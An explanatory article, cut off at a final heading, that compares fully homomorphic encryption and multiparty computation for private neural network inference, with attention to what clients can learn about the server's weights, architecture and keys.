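# What private neural network inference reveals about the server's model: fully homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation compared

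## What private inference promises to the client and to the server

Private inference is a family of cryptographic methods for running a neural network when one party holds the input, another holds the network, and neither wants to show the other what it has. For example, a hospital that cannot legally upload a scan can use it to get a diagnosis from a company that will not ship its diagnostic model to customers. The two main approaches are fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets the company's server compute on the scan while it stays encrypted, and multiparty computation (MPC), in which the hospital and the company exchange messages to compute the answer without either seeing the other's data. Both protect the scan, but how well they protect the model varies a good deal between designs.

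In the standard setting, a client holds a private input x and a server holds the weights W, the numbers set by training. The client should learn f(W, x), the network's answer, and the server should learn nothing. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023) write the task as a function with two outputs, f(image, model) = (label, ∅). The empty set is the server's output, meaning that the server does not see even the prediction.

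It is easy to protect either the client's input or the server's model if the other can be exposed. For example, the server could send the whole model to the client, which would keep the input private but reveal the model. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) lists both data privacy and model confidentiality as goals. It justifies the second on the grounds that models are expensive to develop and train, which makes their weights valuable intellectual property.

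### The trusted third party

Researchers define security for such protocols by comparing them with an ideal process that uses a third party both sides trust completely. The client gives the third party x, and the server gives it W. The third party computes f(W, x), tells the client the answer, and reveals nothing else to anyone. A real protocol, which consists only of messages between client and server, counts as secure if neither side learns more than it would in the ideal process. Ran Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes this as the idea common to earlier definitions, which require running the protocol to be "just as good" as the idealized process.

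Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, give a version for neural networks. Call everything the client sees during a run its view. There must be an efficient algorithm, a simulator, that produces a fake view which no efficient test can tell from the real one, and the simulator gets only the answer and some public information:

Simulator(public information, f(W, x)) ≈ the client's view

If such a simulator exists, the client could have generated the messages itself once it had the answer, so they reveal nothing further about W. The condition for the server is stricter because its simulator gets only the public information.

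A protocol that meets this definition can still reveal the model through either item in the brackets. Suppose a network has one weight and one bias, f(x) = wx + b. A client that asks for f(0) and f(1) receives b and w + b, which together give it the whole model. The trusted third party would have given it the same two numbers. Real networks are much harder to reconstruct from their answers, but that difficulty comes from the networks, not the cryptography. Shen and colleagues treat the whole model architecture as public information, including the number of layers, the size or type of each layer, and the activation functions.

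The comparison does reveal some leaks that no message contains. SecMoE, by Shen and colleagues, addresses one in mixture-of-experts networks, where a small gating network sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one of many subnetworks. The server computes with its own weights unencrypted, so in a naive protocol it could see which subnetwork it was using and learn something about the client's text. A trusted third party would not have revealed this to the server. Running every subnetwork on every token closes the leak but loses the reduction in computation that such networks are built to provide. SecMoE instead has the server select the weights under encryption, so that it multiplies by one subnetwork without learning which one.

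### Linear layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a bias. For a single output number that means

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the convolutions common in image recognition are sums of the same form. The result y is the pre-activation. An activation then changes each y separately. The best-known one, ReLU, computes max(0, y): it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations the whole chain would collapse into a single linear layer.

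*Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, uses handwritten digit recognition as its example. The input is the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel picture. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. A designer first chooses the network's architecture, which is the number, types, order and sizes of its layers. Training then adjusts the weights in those layers.

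Cryptographic methods handle linear layers far more efficiently than activations because they support additions and multiplications directly, whereas ReLU needs a comparison with zero. Diaa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that activations can take up to 93% of MPC inference time. They counted nine rounds of communication for a ReLU in CrypTen, a software library for MPC. Much of the difference between private inference systems is in how they handle activations.

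### Fully homomorphic encryption

Ordinary encryption makes data useless to anyone without the key, including a server that is supposed to compute on it. In the late 1970s, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed an encryption scheme in which operations on ciphertexts perform corresponding operations on the encrypted numbers. Early schemes supported either addition or multiplication. Craig Gentry's 2009 scheme was the first to support both, so it could compute anything that can be built from them.

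An FHE scheme has four algorithms, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, set out compactly. The client runs key generation and obtains a secret key, a public key and a set of evaluation keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the rest to the server along with its encrypted input. The server runs the evaluation algorithm on the ciphertext, and the client decrypts what comes back. The scheme is correct if

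Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

In some schemes this holds exactly for whole numbers up to a fixed size. In CKKS, a scheme for real numbers that suits neural networks, it holds to within a small error.

In its pure form, private inference by FHE needs only one message in each direction, but it requires a lot of computation. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate the list of numbers packed into a ciphertext, so designers have to replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it. Every ciphertext also contains noise, a small random error that the scheme needs for security. The noise grows with each operation, and if it passes a threshold, decryption gives a wrong result. The server can reset the noise by bootstrapping, which means running the decryption procedure under encryption to produce a cleaner ciphertext of the same numbers, but this is slow. If the computation is short and known in advance,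 the designer can choose parameters large enough to avoid bootstrapping.

Semantic security, the usual security guarantee of FHE, protects the client's data by ensuring that someone without the key learns nothing from a ciphertext about its contents. The client has the key and receives a ciphertext computed with the server's weights, so protecting the server requires a further property called circuit privacy.

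### Secret sharing

MPC needs less computation than fully homomorphic encryption but more communication. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a standard textbook by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, describes how MPC went from a theoretical curiosity in the 1980s to a tool for building real systems. One basic MPC technique is secret sharing, which splits a number x into a random number x₀, given to one party, and x₁ = x − x₀, given to the other. Each share alone is a random number, but together they add up to x.

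A small example shows why this suits linear layers. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100, so counting past 99 returns to 0. The secret x is 7, the client's share is 61 and the server's is 46. The shares add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The parties want to compute 3x + 5, and both know the 3 and the 5.

| Step | Client's share | Server's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61 | 46 | 7 |
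| Each multiplies by 3 | 83 | 38 | 21 |
| The server adds 5 | 83 | 43 | 26 |

The answer, 26, is correct, and the parties exchanged no messages while computing it. The client could not have told from its 61 whether the secret was 7 or any other number below 100.

In private inference the client must not know the 3, so it cannot multiply its own share. Many systems use homomorphic encryption here, and *Falcon* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. With the numbers above, the client encrypts 61 and sends it. The server adds its own 46 under encryption, multiplies by 3 and adds 5, which gives it an encryption of 26 that it cannot read. It subtracts a random number, say 90, and sends the result back. The client decrypts 36 and the server keeps 90. These are new shares of 26, and the client has seen only one random-looking number. A protocol that uses homomorphic encryption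 for the linear layers and MPC for the activations is called a mixed protocol.

ReLU cannot go share by share. Let the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, so that the client's 61 means −39. If each party applied ReLU to its own share of 7, the results would be 0 and 46, which add up to 46, when the right answer is 7. Multiplying two shared numbers x and y also takes communication. The parties prepare shares of random numbers a, b and c beforehand, with c = ab, and then reveal to each other the masked values A = a + x and B = b + y. From these each can work out its share of

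xy = A·y − B·a + c

with one round of messages. They must throw the triple away afterwards, since using it twice would leak data. Polynomials are within reach by this route, but an exact ReLU needs something else.

### Garbled circuits

Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, from the 1980s, are one way to do the comparison. The parties write the function as a circuit of AND and XOR gates. One of them, the garbler, chooses two random strings for every wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's truth table so that a pair of input strings decrypts only the matching output string. The other party, the evaluator, receives the garbled circuit and the strings for the garbler's input bits. It gets the strings for its own bits by oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets a receiver obtain one of two items without seeing the other and without the sender learning which it chose. The evaluator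 then evaluates the circuit gate by gate. It obtains one string per wire without learning which bit the string stands for, and can decode only the output.

For a ReLU on shared numbers, the circuit adds the two shares, checks the sign and produces fresh shares of the result. The number of communication rounds does not depend on the circuit's depth, which helps on slow connections, but the amount of data sent can be large. Mann and colleagues explain that in a widely used variant, XOR gates need no transfer, while each AND gate requires sending twice as many bits as the security parameter. At the usual 128 bits, that is 32 bytes per AND gate, and a large network has many ReLUs.

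### Semi-honest parties and malicious clients

Everything so far assumes that both sides follow the protocol. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows every step but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. In the example above, a client that reports 84 instead of 83 changes the shared value from 26 to 27, and the server cannot detect this with plain secret sharing.

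Most published systems prove security only against semi-honest parties. *Gecko* (2026), an FHE-based design in which the client runs a public first part of the network itself, explicitly assumes that every submission comes from a valid raw input passed through the prescribed encoder, so its proof does not cover a client who sends anything else. Designers accept this limit mainly because of the overhead of malicious security. Mann and colleagues describe one general conversion to malicious security that relies on special Intel hardware to sign each message and roughly triples inference time.

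Some papers assume a semi-honest server and a malicious client. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues justified this threat model by arguing that clients "are many, have varying incentives, and can behave arbitrarily". In the conference slides for *MUSE*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues added that there is only one server, while clients can easily stay anonymous. Mann and colleagues add that clients are less regulated and less well protected than service providers, so an attacker may also take over an honest client.

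The damage is also unequal. All clients query the same weights, so a single client who extracts them can pass them on to anyone, and the provider cannot get them back. A provider has a reputation, customers and usually a regulator, and could lose all its business if caught cheating. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) builds this difference in trust into its formal definition of security, which requires one simulator for a server that follows the protocol and another for a client that does not.

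A semi-honest server returns the right answer by assumption, and FHE alone gives the client no way to check it. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system that runs language models under FHE on graphics processors, excludes servers that return wrong results from its threat model. The secrecy of the model, however, depends on the client's honesty.

### Weights, architecture and behaviour

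The server may want to keep secret the values of its model's weights, the model's architecture, or its behaviour (which answers it gives to which inputs). Nearly all the systems that Mann and colleagues surveyed aim to protect the weights, but only some try to protect the architecture.

Recent work still treats the architecture as public. In *OptiPrime* (2026), a mixed protocol, the weights are private and the architecture and tensor dimensions are public. Zhu and colleagues assume that both parties know the architecture, and cite earlier mixed systems that do the same. Xu and colleagues count the number of layers and each layer's type, dimensions and bit width as public. Diaa and colleagues also include the mean and standard deviation of the training set, which describe the server's data rather than its network.

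Protocols that work layer by layer would reveal most of the architecture to the client even if it were not assumed to be public. MPC hides the inputs to a function that both parties know, and in private inference the architecture is that function and the weights are an input. *SECO* (2024) gives the example of Delphi, an influential mixed protocol in which the client has to generate randomness for every linear layer and so learns the number of layers and the shape of each.

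Some protocols hide part of the model's architecture from the client. *CrypTFlow2* (2020) can hide filter sizes, strides and whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected, if it uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. The paper ranks this protection above that of tools based on oblivious transfer and below that of tools based on FHE, and leaves fuller protection to future work. *C2PI* (2023) hides the architecture of the later layers by running them on the server without cryptography, starting at a point where tests suggest that nobody could reconstruct the client's picture from the intermediate values. *SECO* splits the network across three servers, and the client communicates with a gateway server that holds only part of it. SECO also discusses a simpler two-server version as a straightforward extension of Delphi. In that version, the architecture of the second part can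 stay secret from the client, but the two servers could collude and try to reconstruct the client's input. Both C2PI and this two-server version give the client a weaker guarantee in exchange for hiding the architecture.

FHE looks better placed to hide the architecture, since the client only sends one ciphertext and receives one back. Mann and colleagues conclude that non-interactive systems can keep the structure of the network secret. Yet Gecko and Cerium, which both use FHE, assume a known architecture. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude from their guarantee whatever an observer could infer from the size or structure of the computation, including which model is running. The keys can also reveal information about the network. In the CKKS setup that Zhu and colleagues describe, the client generates the keys, and the parameters have to suit the number of successive multiplications. A client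 that makes keys for a system without bootstrapping therefore learns roughly how deep the network can be. FHE thus seems to make a secret architecture possible, but few systems appear to promise one. Revealing the architecture is a small loss for a provider that has retrained a published design such as BERT, and a larger one for a provider that has invested in its own design.

The client uses the protocol to get the model's answers, so no useful protocol can hide the model's behaviour from the client. Diaa and colleagues leave the problem of clients copying the model from its answers to defences applied during training, and Jayashankar and colleagues put it out of scope. Gecko treats the class probabilities that a client receives as an intended disclosure. It aims only to ensure that moving part of the network to the client does not make the rest easier to copy than it would be if the whole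 model ran under FHE.

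## Inference done wholly under encryption: from CryptoNets to Orion

In pure, one-round FHE inference, the server runs the whole network, including activations, on data it cannot read. The client takes no part in that computation, which helps keep the model secret but makes the server's work very slow.

### One request from start to finish

In the hospital example, the company tells the hospital which encryption parameters to use and how to arrange the scan's pixels. The hospital then generates its keys and uploads the evaluation keys, which it can reuse for later scans. One evaluation key lets the server multiply two ciphertexts, and others let it rotate the numbers inside a ciphertext. A deep network needs further keys for bootstrapping. The hospital then encrypts the scan and sends it.

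A CKKS ciphertext holds a row of numbers in positions called slots. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) gives the typical row length as 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁷, or 16,384 to 131,072 numbers. The server cannot efficiently pick out a single slot, so it has to build every layer from additions, multiplications and rotations of whole rows.

The weights stay unencrypted on the server, which Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025), in *FHEON*, describe as typical when the provider owns the model. Suppose a linear layer has two inputs and two outputs:

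y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂

y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

The ciphertext holds (x₁, x₂). The server multiplies it by (a, d) to get (ax₁, dx₂). It also rotates the original ciphertext by one place, which gives (x₂, x₁), and multiplies that by (b, c) to get (bx₂, cx₁). Adding the two results gives (y₁, y₂), still encrypted. A layer with n inputs and n outputs takes about n rotations by this method. Orion, a framework that turns ordinary networks into FHE programs, regroups the steps so that the number of rotations grows only with the square root of n. It also rewrites convolutions as matrices, so the same method handles all linear layers.

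After the last layer the server returns the encrypted scores, and the hospital decrypts them.

### Polynomials in place of activations

Systems based on BFV, a scheme for exact whole numbers, have to replace ReLU with a polynomial, as CKKS systems do. Njungle and colleagues trace private inference under homomorphic encryption back to CryptoNets, a 2016 system from a first generation of designs that used low-degree polynomials. These designs replaced the activation with a simple function such as x² during both training and inference, so the network learned to work with it.

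Squaring takes one multiplication, but it suits only shallow networks because repeated squaring makes large values grow quickly. A pre-activation of 10 becomes 100 after one squaring and 100 million after three. Njungle and colleagues note that designers of this generation built custom networks of limited depth and tested them only on very simple tasks.

Later systems train with an ordinary activation and replace it with a close polynomial approximation when they run under encryption. ReLU is hard to approximate because it has a sharp corner at zero. Orion computes it as x multiplied by a step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It approximates the step with three polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27, feeding the output of each into the next. The result has degree 6,075 but needs only 13 multiplications in sequence, because each multiplication can double the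 degree. Multiplying by x brings the total to 14. SiLU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, needs one polynomial of degree 127 and seven multiplications in sequence.

These approximations are accurate only over a fixed range. Orion therefore runs the training data through the network beforehand, records how large the values get in each layer, and inserts multiplications that scale them down to between −1 and 1. An input very unlike the training data could still push a value outside the range, where the polynomial no longer approximates the activation and the answer may be wrong.

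### Lookup tables in TFHE

TFHE, a scheme for single bits and small whole numbers, can evaluate an activation exactly during bootstrapping, which in this scheme can apply a function while reducing the noise. The server writes the function's values into a table. The encrypted number determines how far the table rotates, which brings the right entry to the first position. The server then extracts that entry as a fresh ciphertext without learning which one it is. For ReLU on whole numbers from −8 to 7, the table has 16 entries, with eight zeros for the negative numbers followed by the numbers 0 to 7.

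This requires the network to run on small whole numbers, and in the basic form every activation value needs its own lookup. Njungle and colleagues call TFHE inherently slow on large data because, unlike CKKS, it cannot process many values in parallel. They add that networks built on it usually have only a few layers and do poorly on complex tasks. *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu, Wang and Fisch, 2025) reports that a newer variant, relaxed functional bootstrapping, is orders of magnitude faster, but it also reports an attack on that variant.

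### Why deep networks need bootstrapping

CKKS stores a fraction as a whole number by multiplying it by a scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000, 3.142 becomes 3142 and 2 becomes 2000. Their product is 6,284,000, which has a scale of a million, so the server divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale and gets 6284, which represents 6.284. In CKKS, each division uses up one of a fixed supply of factors that the client built into the ciphertext. The number of factors left is the ciphertext's level, and the server can't do any more multiplications when the level is zero.

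Bootstrapping restores the levels but uses many of them itself, typically 13 to 15. Ebel and colleagues chose parameters that leave ten usable levels after each bootstrapping. More levels would mean fewer bootstrappings, but each bootstrapping would take longer, and so would every operation at the higher levels.

Their measurements, all on a single processor thread, give an idea of the scale:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Activation | Multiplications in sequence | Bootstrappings | Rotations | Time (seconds) |
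|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLA | 0.10 | square | 5 | 0 | 73 | 0.23 |
| AlexNet | 23.3 | ReLU | 109 | 15 | 1,470 | 337 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | ReLU | 287 | 37 | 836 | 618 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | SiLU | 154 | 19 | 836 | 301 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | SiLU | 395 | 351 | 143,217 | 32,324 |

LoLA, a small network for handwritten digits, finishes before its levels run out. ResNet-20, an image classifier, runs out long before it finishes. In the ReLU version, its 19 activations take 14 multiplications each and account for 266 of the 287 multiplications. Replacing ReLU with SiLU halves the number of multiplications per activation and roughly halves the running time. Across the networks that Ebel and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the change made inference 1.77 times faster on average and lowered accuracy by 2.1%. ResNet-50 needs so many more bootstrappings partly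 because its larger pictures fill several ciphertexts, each of which must be refreshed.

Each choice of where to bootstrap changes the levels available to every later layer. Waiting until the levels run out often leads to more bootstrappings in total, especially in networks like ResNet whose connections skip over layers. Orion builds a graph of all the levels at which each layer could run, weights each step by its estimated time, and finds the shortest path from input to output. The search took about two seconds for ResNet-20. Orion needed 351 bootstrappings for ResNet-50, while an earlier framework used 8,480 on a similar network.

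Bootstrapping still takes up most of the running time. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* reports that it accounted for between 63% and 82% of Orion's running time on three ResNet models. The paper's system, SAFHIRE, avoids bootstrapping by handing the activations to the client, so emphasizing the time bootstrapping takes helps the paper's case, but Orion's figures also suggest that bootstrapping dominates.

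ResNet-50 took about nine hours to process one picture, so Ebel and colleagues could check it against the unencrypted network with only a single encrypted run. The survey *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that running time and memory limit the method to "severely reduced models and datasets". Cerium runs language models under FHE on graphics processors, which suggests that better hardware can raise that limit considerably.

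### No messages between the layers

*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) calls FHE-based inference "more secure against layer-by-layer attacks", such as a malicious client's attempt to extract the model. The paper states this as background, without a proof, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

Someone who can choose a linear layer's inputs and see its outputs can recover all its weights and biases. This takes n + 1 well-chosen queries for a layer with n inputs, just as two queries were enough for the network wx + b. In an interactive protocol, the client holds a share of each layer's result and must send something back before the next layer can run, so a client that breaks the rules can interfere at every layer. In one-round FHE, the client chooses only the input to the first layer and sees only the output of the last. To find a weight in the tenth layer, it would have to work through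 the nine layers before it and all the layers after it.

The server holds the intermediate results as ciphertexts, and the client's secret key could decrypt all of them. The protection therefore depends on the server never sending them to the client.

It also covers only the inner layers. Xue and colleagues designed an attack that changes a network's predictions using only chosen inputs and the returned scores, and they count all current FHE-based methods among its targets. The attack needed three to eight times fewer queries than earlier similar attacks.

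### What the client can infer about the architecture

The client never receives a description of the network, but it sees the encryption parameters, the list of keys it has to make, the input format and the time the server takes. Published results show that each of these can depend on the network. It is less clear how much of an architecture a client could reconstruct from them.

The link is best documented in systems without bootstrapping, where the encryption parameters give the client a rough upper limit on the network's depth. For the LoLA network, an earlier compiler needed ten multiplications in sequence and Orion needed five. This reduction let Ebel and colleagues halve the number of coefficients in each ciphertext polynomial, from 2¹⁴ to 2¹³, at the same security level. Bootstrapping should mostly remove this clue, because the server can refresh the ciphertext as often as needed and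 use the same parameters for a network of 20 layers or 110.

The rotation keys may reveal more. The server needs a separate key for each distance by which it rotates a ciphertext, and only the client, which holds the secret key, can make one. Orion works out which keys are needed when it compiles a network, and the distances depend on the shapes of the layers. In a real service, the server would have to tell the client which keys to generate, and the client could use that list to narrow down the layer sizes. This is an inference from how Orion works, since Ebel and colleagues do not discuss the keys as a leak. The list would be an incomplete guide, because it gives the distances but not how often the server uses each, and some keys are for bootstrapping and don't depend on the network's layers. A server could also ask every client for the same standard set of keys and combine those rotations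 to make others, though this would be slower.

The input format reveals less, because many networks share the image size and number of color channels that the client has to know. Under TFHE, the lookup tables stay on the server, so the client doesn't need to learn which activation function the network uses.

Response time is harder to hide. The server cannot read the data, so it performs the same operations for every input, and a client can measure the time accurately by repeating a query. Ebel and colleagues found that the number of rotations correlates more closely with the amount of arithmetic in a network than with its number of weights. Time alone is ambiguous, though. ResNet-20 with SiLU took 301 seconds and AlexNet with ReLU took 337, although AlexNet has 86 times as many weights. A client would also have to guess what hardware the server uses. Njungle and colleagues exclude side-channel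 attacks, which include timing attacks, from their threat model, and say that most work on homomorphic encryption does the same.

All these clues concern the architecture. The client could learn the values of the weights only from the returned ciphertext, either from the scores or from traces that the computation leaves in the noise.

### What the client's secrecy depends on

The client gets strong privacy. The server sees ciphertexts and their sizes but learns nothing about the scan, provided that the mathematical problem underlying the encryption is hard and the client is careful about what it decrypts.

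The problem is called learning with errors. Given a table of known numbers A and a list b, find the secret list s in

As + e = b (mod q)

where e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors this is a system of linear equations that any computer can solve. With them, and with enough unknowns, nobody knows a practical method.

A toy version with one unknown shows how encryption uses this. All arithmetic is modulo 100, and the secret key is 7. To encrypt the bit 1, the client picks a random number, say 23, and a small error, 2. It computes 23 × 7 + 50 + 2 = 213, which is 13 modulo 100, and sends the pair (23, 13). For the bit 0, it would leave out the 50. To decrypt, it subtracts 23 × 7 from 13 and gets 52, which is close to 50, so the bit was 1. Adding ciphertexts also adds their errors, and once the total error reaches 25, the client can no longer tell a 1 from a 0.

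CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a version of the learning with errors (LWE) problem that replaces lists of numbers with polynomials. Using polynomials makes the scheme much faster, but it also gives the problem extra structure that an attacker might exploit. Cryptographers call such problems structured lattice problems.

On November 30, 2026, two weeks after briefing members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that exploits structure of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes an attack on certain structured problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. Its running time grows far more slowly with polynomial size than cryptographers had expected. The attack is useless in practice against the current US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. CIRG estimates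 that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of those standards. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems.

CIRG does not mention FHE. Orion's polynomials belong to power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the family that the attack concerns, but CIRG estimates the attack's difficulty only for the US standards. Its estimates don't cover the parameters that CKKS uses, so they don't show whether the attack threatens FHE.

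Later comments also concern lattice cryptography in general. Before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though there was no imminent danger. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of polynomials involved. Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that no practical attack exists. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, judges in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026)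 disclosed other weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which they said were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The client's own actions are a more immediate concern. In the toy example, someone who learned that the ciphertext (23, 13) held a 1 and that its error was exactly 2 could write 23s = 61 modulo 100. Only s = 7 satisfies this equation, so that person would have the key. Recovering a real key takes many such equations, but anything that reveals the errors still puts the key at risk.

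CKKS leaves the error in the decrypted number as a small inaccuracy, so anyone who knows both the exact and decrypted results can subtract them to find the error. In 2021 Li and Micciancio used this to recover secret keys from most of the mainstream CKKS libraries. They also defined a stricter security standard, IND-CPA-D, which requires a scheme to stay secure even when an attacker sees decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts.

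Checri, Sirdey and colleagues showed in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* that exact schemes such as BFV and TFHE are vulnerable, although cryptographers at first thought them immune because their decryption rounds the error away. Rounding fails when the noise grows too large, and the point at which it fails reveals how large the noise was. They recovered full keys from several widely used libraries, in most cases within a few minutes to a little over an hour on an ordinary laptop. The HElib library withstood the attack because it tracks the noise and does not decrypt when the noise might be too large. The general remedy is to choose parameters that make decryption errors extremely unlikely, which slows the computation.

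That remedy does not work for relaxed functional bootstrapping. Liu and colleagues recovered keys from every existing version of it within ten minutes, even when bootstrapping failures were negligibly rare. They also propose a fix that causes almost no slowdown.

In one-round inference the hospital normally keeps its decrypted scores, so a server that follows the protocol never gets the data needed for these attacks. The risk arises if the hospital sends scores back, perhaps to query a doubtful diagnosis, or publishes them at full precision. The attacker in the formal definition also chooses the inputs and the computation, whereas a server does not usually know what is in the scan. If the key did leak, however, the company could read every scan the hospital had encrypted with it.

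## What the returned ciphertext can reveal about the weights

Ciphertext noise can put the server's weights at risk as well as the client's key. Kluczniak and Santato (2025), in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that ordinary FHE security protects only the encrypted message, not the server's computation, so a returned ciphertext "may completely leak the circuit". The circuit is the function the server computed, which in private inference includes the weights.

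One-round FHE can reveal more than the final output. The client decrypts only the last layer's result, but the ciphertext holds more than the number it decrypts to, and semantic security does not stop the client from examining the rest.

This gap goes back to the task for which researchers usually define FHE, which Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) call outsourced computation in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. In this task, the client supplies both the data and the function, so the server has nothing to hide. Viand et al. note that in practice the server often chooses the function and adds its own private inputs, as a company does when it offers predictions from its model. Peng (2019) likewise explains in *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* that semantic security is enough when the function is public, but that a private prediction model also needs circuit privacy.

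### What circuit privacy requires

The usual definition, from Gentry's work in 2009, uses a simulator, like the definition of a secure protocol. The simulator gets the client's public key pk and the result of the computation, but not the circuit C. It must produce a ciphertext that looks like the server's:

Δ( Sim(pk, C(m₁, …, mₖ)), Eval(pk, C, ct₁, …, ctₖ) ) ≤ negl(λ)

Here m₁ to mₖ are the client's inputs and ct₁ to ctₖ are their encryptions. Δ is the statistical distance between two distributions of ciphertexts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The security parameter λ is roughly the number of bits of security, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. In words, the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer does.

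This definition doesn't fit CKKS, because the simulator starts from the exact result, while the server's ciphertext decrypts to the result plus an error. Kluczniak and Santato observe that the size of that error alone can reveal how large the circuit is or how its parts connect.

One definition of circuit privacy for approximate schemes uses a game. An attacker chooses some inputs and two circuits that would give the same results on them if computed exactly. The server runs one of the circuits, and the attacker tries to tell which from the returned ciphertext. In private inference, the circuits could be networks with different weights that give the same scores for a particular scan. The attacker also knows all the randomness used to generate the keys and encrypt the inputs, as a real client would. However, the game assumes that the keys and encryptions are generated honestly, so it covers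 semi-honest clients but not malicious ones.

### Why the noise depends on the weights

In an exact scheme, the client removes the noise from the answer by rounding, so it can see the noisy value first. In CKKS, the noise stays in the answer.

Kluczniak and Santato restate the rules for how this error grows from the original CKKS paper. If two ciphertexts hold the numbers m₀ and m₁ with errors e₀ and e₁, then

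error of the sum = e₀ + e₁

error of the product = m₀e₁ + m₁e₀ + e₀e₁ + e_mult

The last term depends on the scheme's parameters and on the two ciphertexts. The first two terms contain the numbers themselves, so two multiplications with the same answer can leave different errors. Suppose both errors are 0.01, and ignore e_mult:

| Product | Exact answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 12 | 0.0801 |
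| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.0701 |

In private inference, the weights are usually unencrypted and so have no encryption error. But multiplying an encrypted input by a weight also multiplies the input's error by that weight, so the noise in the result still depends on the weight.

A client may also be able to estimate the network's depth from the noise in the returned ciphertext, because multiplications increase noise much more than additions do. Fu, Lin and Inge (2018), in *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing*, a student project at Harvard, warned that a client might learn the number of layers in a proprietary network from the damage noise does to its results, but they did not test this. Bootstrapping would complicate such an estimate because it reduces the noise during the computation.

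The length of a ciphertext can be a more direct clue to how many multiplications produced it. In SEAL, a widely used FHE library, multiplying ciphertexts with M and N parts gives one with M + N − 1 parts (Microsoft, 2016). A fresh ciphertext has two parts, so one multiplication gives three, and multiplying the result by another fresh ciphertext gives four. Relinearization reduces the ciphertext to two parts again and hides the count, but SEAL did not apply it by default in 2016. Fu and colleagues, who built their system on SEAL, skipped it because it takes time and their computations were shallow.

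### Four ways to clean a ciphertext

The most common remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds a large random error to the ciphertext before returning it. In the example above, an error with a typical size of 1,000 would make 0.0801 and 0.0701 practically impossible to tell apart. The server also adds a fresh encryption of zero, which leaves the message unchanged but replaces the ciphertext's other random part. That part could otherwise also carry traces of the computation.

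In an exact scheme such as BFV, the client's rounding removes both the flood and the ordinary noise if their total stays below the threshold, so the answer is still exact. The encryption parameters must be large enough to leave room for the flood. *Optimal Communication Unbalanced Private Set Union* (2024), which concerns comparing private lists, combines flooding with modulus switching, which scales the ciphertext down to smaller numbers and so shortens what the server sends.

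Repeated bootstrapping needs less noise. Ducas and Stehlé proposed in 2016 that the server add a moderate amount of noise, bootstrap the ciphertext, and repeat both steps several times. Each round removes more of the trace left by the computation. Bootstrapping already takes up most of the running time of deep networks under FHE, so extra rounds would be slow, although the server needs them only for the ciphertext it returns.

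The server can instead add randomness while it computes, so the final noise no longer depends on the circuit. Kluczniak and Santato call this re-randomizing the computation and cite such schemes from 2016 and 2022.

The fourth method is to keep the final ciphertext away from the client. The client enters its secret key into an MPC protocol, the server enters the ciphertext, and the client receives only the decrypted answer. The extra messages mean the exchange takes more than one round. This method also works less well for CKKS, because the decrypted answer still contains the error. Kluczniak and Santato warn that such an error may reveal information about another party's data even when the protocol itself leaks nothing.

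Before their paper, formal work on cleaning ciphertexts dealt only with exact schemes. CKKS, which many inference systems use, had no such analysis.

### What flooding costs in CKKS

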